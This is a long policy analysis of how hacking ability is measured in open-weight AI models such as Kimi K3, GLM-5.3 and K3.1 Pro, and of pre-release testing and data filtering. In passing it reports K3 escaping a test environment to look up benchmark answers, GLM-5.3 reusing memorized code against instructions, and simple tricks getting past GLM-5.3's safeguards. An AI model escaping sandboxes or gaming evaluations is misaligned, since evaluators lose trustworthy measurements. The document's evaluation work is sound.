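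Biology would have been much harder to test this way. If K3 had refused the questions, as gpt-oss did before OpenAI retrained it, the institutes could have learned almost nothing about its knowledge from its score. Their assessment contains no biology results and doesn't cover alignment, which is whether a model does what its developer and users intend, for example by obeying a restriction that gets in the way of its task.

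### Two tests of hacking

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A grading tool runs the code and records how far it gets, with each task worth up to 16 points. The weakest exploits only reach the faulty code or crash the program. Better ones can read and change the program's memory, and still better ones can control which instruction the program carries out next. The best achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code.

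"The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

These are the main results, with the ExploitBench scores as given by Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

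| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

The gap on ExploitBench is too wide to be explained by which 41 flaws the test happens to include. Estimates from the smallest counts are less certain. If K3's true success rate on such exploits were 7%, it would still score 0 out of 41 about one time in twenty. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

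The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capability, which is more than a criminal with an ordinary subscription would get. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for judging marginal risk, because anyone could already download it. K3 beat it by eight points on ExploitBench and by six steps on the network. The institutes did not say whether they considered this a significant advance.

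The network is also easier to attack than most real ones because no staff watch for intruders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a route through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Both tests may have understated K3's ability, because K3 uses more tokens than most models and a fixed token limit restricts it more. The limit can greatly affect results. In a study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex managed hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens. With ten million, it managed tasks that take a person 10.5 hours.

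Small errors in the set-up can distort results even more. Japan's AI Safety Institute later ran ExploitBench on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and the model averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the testers found in the logs that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mainly so that the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. Nothing suggests that the K3 test had this problem, since the model got halfway through the network on average. Still, a low score from a hurried test on unfamiliar hosting is worth checking for set-up errors.

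### How far open models trail in hacking

UK AISI estimates the lag by finding a leading closed model that did about as well as the open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. The comparison it published in July 2026 used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. Each model had five attempts per task. Only eight tasks required an expert with ten or more years of experience, and 43 were suitable for a beginner or someone with up to three years of experience.

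GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The newer range of lag estimates is slightly too narrow. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself, so V4-Pro's lag on that network must be more than seven months. UK AISI treats results from such cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

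Estimates by other methods are similar. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a task takes a person, put open models 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based Epoch AI's figure on the newer GLM-5.3. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate, although one strong release could quickly change it.

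K3's lag is uncertain because CAISI had only the ExploitBench result to place the model on its common scale, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. On that scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it ten times out of eleven with 400 more points. UK AISI planned to test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

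### What a government can do with the notice

A lag of half a year gives a government time to prepare, because the hacking ability of today's best closed models is a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download. The most direct way to use that time is to give defenders access to the closed models. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A government could arrange similar access for hospitals, water companies and its own departments.

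It can also press for faster security fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet delivered them to users. Once such a model is available, any delay between publishing a fix and delivering it is more dangerous.

Most organisations have more known flaws than they can repair at once. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that, when choosing which to repair first, they consider which flaws an open model has exploited, along with the usual severity ratings and whether outsiders can reach the affected machine. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better choices. It warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since attackers can give the model better tools and more attempts.

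All of this takes weeks or months, so the four days between the K3 assessment and the release of the weights were enough time to issue a warning but not to fix much.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

The reassuring result for K3 was soon out of date as a guide to open models. On 14 August, 22 days after the joint assessment, Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws. By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

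Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In simulated misuse, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it accepted that defenders could benefit too.

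Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its comparison of safeguards favours its own products. The comparison also matters less than it seems, because better refusals would only have delayed unskilled users until somebody shared a modified copy. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, also has a commercial interest, as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Newsroom America (2026) contrasts his view with Amodei's caution.

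Other testers' results support Anthropic's finding about the model's ability. On 17 September, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In the corrected Japanese test, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in eight of the 41 tasks, including seven where it achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 never took control, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

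These results are stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 can exploit known flaws than that it can find new ones. The Japanese testers point out that the model may have seen the flaws and their fixes in training. Irregular found signs of such memory in a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. The model had used code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. ExploitBench also runs V8 without the protective layers of a real browser, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model could take over someone's computer.

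It is also unclear how much harm has followed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied to Anthropic on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. Lambert's point gives some reason to doubt the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and attacks are still hard to trace to a particular model. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud servers they had taken over, where no AI company could have seen what they were doing.

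Epoch AI's figure also suggests a smaller threat than Anthropic's. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits but weaker at the rest of hacking, which would fit its narrow training. That skill alone is a good reason for companies with unpatched software to patch it quickly.

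### The gap between paid access and publication

Moonshot left eleven days between opening paid access and publishing the weights, and the institutes published their results on the seventh day. Without that gap, they would have had to test K3 after its weights were published, as CAISI did with Z.ai's models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights, and that of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after.

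Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 also left a gap of two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay was a real step toward caution, but it still left Z.ai to choose the testers and decide whether their findings were good enough.

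The British and American institutes chose their own tests of K3 and published the results, but they had no power to delay the release. If K3 had matched the best American models, they could have warned the public and asked Moonshot, a company in Beijing, to wait. UK AISI's fuller tests would begin only after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer prevent their release.

A developer could make the same gap much more useful by giving outside testers the weights at the start, so that they could remove the model's refusals, test its biology capabilities properly and try some extra training. Eleven days would be tight for this, judging by the outside review of gpt-oss. Testers would also have time to look for problems like one that Irregular reported two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the firm had explicitly told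 it not to, and used that code to reach the right answers.

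## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data before release

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before anyone could download it. On 23 October 2026 the company opened paid access to the model and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It also announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the later stages of training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company's reason was that its open models should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

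Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. As this training went on, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and a set of security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between a model's original training and its final training. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security text and exercises but kept the general programming tasks.

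Moonshot may have had motives other than safety for removing the data. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, and K3 had been criticized in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company in that position benefits from announcing restraint, which is a reason to check how much ability the removal took away.

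### A ceiling that moves with the closed models

The "absolute frontier" includes every model, open or closed. If c is the hacking ability of a new open-weight model and F(t) is that of the best closed model available to the public on date t, Moonshot's aim is roughly

c ≤ F(t).

Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot kept that margin for every release, the condition would be c < F(t − 3 months). But Maier reports the margin as a description of K3.1 Pro, not as a promise about later models.

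The idea behind this is reasonable, since the delay would give defenders a head start. Moonshot argues that hacking ability should spread gradually, and that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

However, the aim leaves out both limits that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of its model with existing open models and with a fixed threshold. Moonshot's aim would allow an open model far better at hacking than any earlier one, as long as some closed model was even better.

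Moonshot's aim also sets no level of ability that is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI has rated its closed model Astra "Critical" for hacking. Once a closed model that capable has been public for three months, Moonshot's aim gives no reason to withhold an equally capable open model. In effect, whichever closed developer releases most freely sets the limit for open models. But that developer may have good reasons to sell monitored access to a model that would be dangerous as a download.

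The aim also requires little of a company that already trails the frontier. It would only constrain a developer that had nearly caught up, and that developer would have to compare its own model fairly with its competitors' models. Moonshot made the comparison using a test that nobody else can run.

### What the removal achieved

The test uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution with the software's usual protections switched on. It gets three attempts at each task.

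K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks. A version that Moonshot trained without removing the hacking data solved 90.5%, and the original K3 solved 33.3%. Without the removal, the extra training raised the score by 57 percentage points, and removing the data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points. Maier praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do, but observes that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

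Even the ten-point reduction is uncertain, because the test seems to be very small. Constantin reports a fourth score, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. K3 would have solved 7, K3.1 Pro 17, DeepSeek's model 18 and the unfiltered version 19. The true number of tasks could be a multiple of 21, but four such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If there were 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

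Even if the reduction is real, an attacker could make up for it by trying more often. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a score of 81% in three attempts implies a chance of about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then bring the score to 94%, above what the unfiltered version managed in three. This overstates the attacker's gain, since tasks differ in difficulty and some may be beyond the model however often it tries. Still, two or three extra attempts take little effort for someone working on a copy of the target software.

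An attacker could also restore the missing training by fine-tuning on security exercises, which are easy to find, without repeating the rest of Moonshot's work. The 90.5% score is a rough guide to what this might recover, though a specialist could do better by training for hacking alone. If Moonshot wants its rule to cover what people can do with the weights, it should compare closed models with the strongest version that fine-tuning can produce. OpenAI tried to find that version of gpt-oss in its worst-case fine-tuning test.

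### Why programming skill brings hacking skill with it

Moonshot removed hacking data only from the later training stages, so anything K3 had learned about security from its original training data was still in the weights when the new training began. More important, Moonshot was trying to make the model better at programming, and writing an exploit is largely programming. Someone writing one reads unfamiliar code, works out how the program uses memory, writes a short program to test an idea, studies the error and tries again. Training a model to repair software gives it practice in almost all of these steps.

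Scores from Artificial Analysis, which Franzen compiled, show where K3.1 Pro improved:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, programming through a command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA, software security | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index, software security | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 47% | 52% |
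| CritPt, research physics | 23% | 25% |

The largest gains came on tests where the model carries out a long series of actions, checks the results and corrects its mistakes. Scores on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning changed much less. Both security scores rose steeply even though Moonshot had removed the security data, as one would expect if those scores depend mostly on general persistence with code. The table can't prove this, because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered version for comparison.

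The results also conflict on whether K3.1 Pro was the best open model for hacking when it came out. DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's own test, but on the Cyber Index K3.1 Pro scored 64% and a newer build of DeepSeek's model scored 57%. The choice of test therefore matters a good deal when applying a rule like Moonshot's.

### UK AISI's test of the released model

Independent evidence on whole attacks came from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. The institute compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that represented the closed frontier in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 and was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

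*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same software and a standard collection of hacking tools, with no internet connection. The institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it.

"Doing Life" simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the network signs its traffic to make tampering harder. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside the network with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. The machines also have current security updates, and user accounts have fewer privileges. "Zero Energy" is the hardest of the three because its designers did not plan a route through it, and a security review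 did not find one.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts finished; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 finished; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 finished | 0 of 10 finished; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 finished | 0 of 12 finished |

K3.1 Pro's slightly higher counts don't show that it is better at hacking, because three successes in ten attempts is practically the same result as two. The zeros are also not conclusive, since a model that finishes Zero Energy one time in five would fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time.

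A successful run cost about $42 in model usage fees, with each attempt limited to 200 million tokens. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, although the second figure is based on a single success. Either amount is trivial compared with what a criminal group could demand from a company whose network it controls.

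K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to trick or modify it. A criminal could get the same help from Moonshot's paid service without downloading anything, at least until Moonshot noticed and closed the account. For hacking, publishing the weights mainly removes Moonshot's chance of noticing. Removing the hacking data doesn't make the model more likely to refuse, because it was meant to reduce what the model can do.

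The ranges are easier than real networks because nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, both Doing Life ranges contained a deliberate route, and none of the ranges included cloud services. The institute did not test exploit writing, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Moonshot's 81% figure. It also had only the released version, so nobody outside Moonshot has measured the effect of removing the data.

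On these ranges, Moonshot stayed within its aim of not extending the absolute frontier. Days before the institute published its results, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy. There is less support for Moonshot's further statement that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models at least three months old, because K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and was level with it.

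That interval fits the four-to-seven-month lag the institute estimated in July and suggests that open models have kept pace while closed ones improved rapidly. According to Faisal, the institute expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Moonshot could then publish a model that breaks into well-secured networks and still keep to its stated aim.

### Filtering facts and filtering skills

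Moonshot's reduction was small, but O'Brien and his colleagues got a large and lasting effect by filtering biology data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all of the text, while others got a version without material that could help someone make a biological weapon. To remove this material, the researchers flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small trained classifier to decide which of these to discard. The classifier mattered because the name of a dangerous virus also appears in news reports and school textbooks.

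Filtering still worked better than defences added after training when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forbidden subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. But that is less than a thousandth of the original training text, and a well-funded attacker could use more. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, which did not test whether a model of that size would infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

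Filtering probably worked well here because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of rare facts. Suppose a particular change to a virus makes it spread more easily. A model cannot confidently deduce this from general biology, because someone had to discover it in a laboratory. If only a few hundred documents mention the change, removing them leaves the model with almost nothing to learn it from. Few other subjects depend on those documents, so the model loses little else.

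Hacking ability doesn't come from such a small set of sources. Ordinary programming material is full of lessons about how programs use memory, handle bad input or check a password, and all of these are useful to an attacker. Removing them all would leave a developer with a model that is poor at programming, and Moonshot is trying to sell a good programming model.

A hacker also gives the model much of the information it needs. A filtered model can nearly always fill gaps in its hacking knowledge from the prompt, because it usually has access to the target. Moonshot's test even included the source code and a hint. In biology, a filtered model can do this only when an attacker has found the right papers or connected the model to a search engine.

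A model can also run an exploit, detect that it failed and revise it within seconds, so it can recover by trial and error what the filter removed from its training data. By contrast, a novice with a faulty laboratory procedure may wait days to learn that it failed, and may not learn why.

The division between facts and skills is not clean. Laboratory work involves a lot of troubleshooting, and OpenAI saw no clear effect on its biology tests after it halved several biology-related parts of gpt-oss's training data. Halving is a weak form of filtering, though, since a fact in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. Hacking also involves some rare facts, such as the details of a particular published flaw. Filtering those out could make a model slower to attack unpatched software, even if it can still find new flaws by reading code.

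Filtering security data hurts legitimate users in a way that filtering weapons data mostly doesn't. Few people need an AI model's help with the rare details of making a virus more dangerous, but every company that writes software needs to find flaws in its own code. If removing the hacking data made K3.1 Pro worse at exploits, it probably also made the model less useful for the security reviews that Moonshot gives as a reason for publishing it.

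Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison between models trained with and without the data. The comparison would be more informative if they also fine-tuned both versions on security exercises and measured how quickly the gap closed. If it closed within a few hours of cheap training, the filter would do little more than delay anyone trying to restore the model's hacking ability.

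### Training the dangerous part separately

A developer that wants both a public version trained on filtered data and a full version for trusted customers has to run the affected training twice. Modular training is an attempt to produce both in one run. The developer trains the model so that sensitive abilities collect in a separate group of weights, then leaves those weights out of the public version.

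One technique of this kind, gradient routing, works by controlling which weights each document can change. Call the shared weights θ and the separate module φ. In ordinary training, every document adjusts both, in whichever direction reduces the model's error L. With gradient routing, a document labelled as sensitive adjusts only the module:

φ ← φ − η ∇L(φ), with θ unchanged,

where η sets the size of the adjustment and ∇L(φ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest as φ changes. Other documents adjust the shared weights. Before publishing, the developer deletes φ. Ideally, the public model then behaves as though it had never seen the sensitive documents, while approved security teams or biologists can use the complete one on the developer's servers.

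In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei described recent research in this area, on "modular training strategies", as a promising way to make open models safer. The research was done by Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research. He did not describe its method or results, so his remark is a reason to look into the idea but not evidence that it works on a frontier model. Anthropic is helping to develop this protection for open models even though it sells closed ones.

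For rare biological facts, modular training could be as strong as filtering, provided that the facts end up in the module. For hacking, it runs into the same problem Moonshot had. Someone has to decide which documents count as sensitive, and if the model can learn to write exploits from ordinary programming, much of that ability will be stored in the shared weights. Deleting the module would then remove the security lessons but leave a model that programs well, which an attacker could retrain with public exercises.

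## The White House testing framework and its exemption for open models

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability to leave in Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the United States, a developer can have the government test a model before release, under a voluntary framework that the Trump administration completed in early August 2026. According to all the first reports, however, the framework covered only closed models.

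### The June order

President Trump began work on the framework on 2 June 2026 by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

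Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, the three agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" who also receive the model early.

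The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch. News reports often blur this sequence. The partners matter because the order is also meant to help defenders. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Defenders need this kind of head start before a model with strong hacking abilities becomes downloadable, and the order does not limit the head start to closed models.

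The order also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model. In practice, though, the government has put heavy pressure on developers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it had to wait until July for permission to launch broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. If that is right, an exemption spares open developers from a de facto licensing requirement as well as paperwork.

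### What officials confirmed and what other people described

An unnamed White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, and said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

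The next day, administration staff briefed a group of companies on the framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from anonymous accounts by people who attended these meetings or heard about them. The table compares their accounts with the text of the order.

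| | Text of the June order | Accounts from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days, preferably with a version close to launch |
| Security during the review | Rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
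| Open models | No separate treatment | Outside the framework, which does not restrict them once released |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Axios' *Scoop*, whose sources also said that the framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several administration officials would share the review instead of a single agency. Nolan heard much the same from a person familiar with the briefing. She takes the limits on employees to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who confirmed the exemption. The agreement between outlets makes these details more credible, but only a handful of companies attended the briefing, so the outlets may have relied on some of the same people.

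Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would show the details only to participating companies. There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train towards a published test and attackers could use it to improve their tools. Those risks don't apply to the definitions and procedures. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this distinction when he told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Another policy analyst, Sam Hammond, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text.

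Five Democratic senators had already asked for a public framework and an appeals process for developers, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right made a similar request, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the August preview, so the companies outside the framework also knew the least about what it covered.

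### The exemption and its planned extension

The exemption reportedly has two parts. The administration defines a covered model as closed-source, which leaves open models out of testing before release. Under a separate clause, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they are released. The administration could keep that clause and still test open models beforehand, because it protects only models that people can already download.

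The definition is also hard to apply before release, because every model is closed until its weights are published. A developer might sell access to a model for two weeks and then publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether such a model counts as closed-source depends on what the developer says it will do later. No public account explains how the framework handles this, or what happens if a developer avoids the review by promising to publish the weights and never does.

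The exemption was provisional from the start. At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that the framework might later include open models, according to Mitchell's sources. About a week later, WIRED reported that the administration planned to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of the earlier position.

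The administration does not appear to have announced that the extension took effect. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The administration could change an unpublished document without telling anyone outside the programme, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether the extension took effect.

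When the extension applies depends on what "frontier level" means. If an open model has to match the best closed model of the day, the extension may never apply, because open models usually trail by several months. Defining the threshold as a fixed level of hacking ability would avoid this problem, and the one described in the June order could work that way. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, has already reached a level at which the government was willing to intervene against a closed model.

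### Competition with China

The administration wants other countries to build on American open models. On the day of the company briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted them to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan also treats leading American open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards. Delaying these models by a month would work against that aim if Chinese developers faced no such delay.

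Commercial interests supported the same policy. Nvidia had helped lead the July open letter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries in the week before the briefing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, believes the exclusion stemmed partly from a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far if it also freed them from risk checks.

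Cairncross argued that traditional regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems. A voluntary testing programme fits that description, so his argument supports avoiding fixed rules more than it supports exempting open models.

The exemption's supporters have a stronger argument when they point out that the framework could not have covered most of the leading open models. It relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials can test Chinese models without the developer's help, but before the weights are released they can test only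 the hosted service, as they did with Kimi K3.

This explains why the framework misses Chinese models, but it doesn't justify exempting American ones. MacCarthy notes that Meta plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2, and both Meta and Nvidia were at the August meeting. The government could have offered them the same review as OpenAI and Anthropic without Beijing's cooperation. Supporters can reply that American open models are not yet good enough at hacking for this to matter, but if so, those models would fall below the threshold and would not need a separate exemption.

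Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. But the boost would come mainly from slowing down closed American models, so reviewing American open models as well would not remove it and might increase it. A faster review, or a way to extend it to Chinese developers, would better address this concern.

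MacCarthy would try to reach Chinese developers by making compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. He argues that the exemption for open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate, just before talks on AI safety planned for September. That incentive would require a compulsory scheme, because a Chinese developer loses nothing by ignoring a voluntary one.

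### What a month's delay costs

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing in detail that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs that would hurt smaller American developers and research groups. Much of his argument is against compulsory testing, but even an optional review takes staff and time. Campus Technology points out that the biggest companies already have security teams, government contacts and secure ways to share an unreleased model.

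A month is also a long time for an open-weight developer, because a competitor might publish a better model in the meantime and take most of the users.

A high threshold addresses much of this concern. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and a university group or small start-up is unlikely to build one of the world's best hacking models. The burden would fall mostly on firms such as Meta, Nvidia and Amazon. A well-funded start-up that trains one very strong model could be an exception, and the government could help such firms by supplying testers and secure computers.

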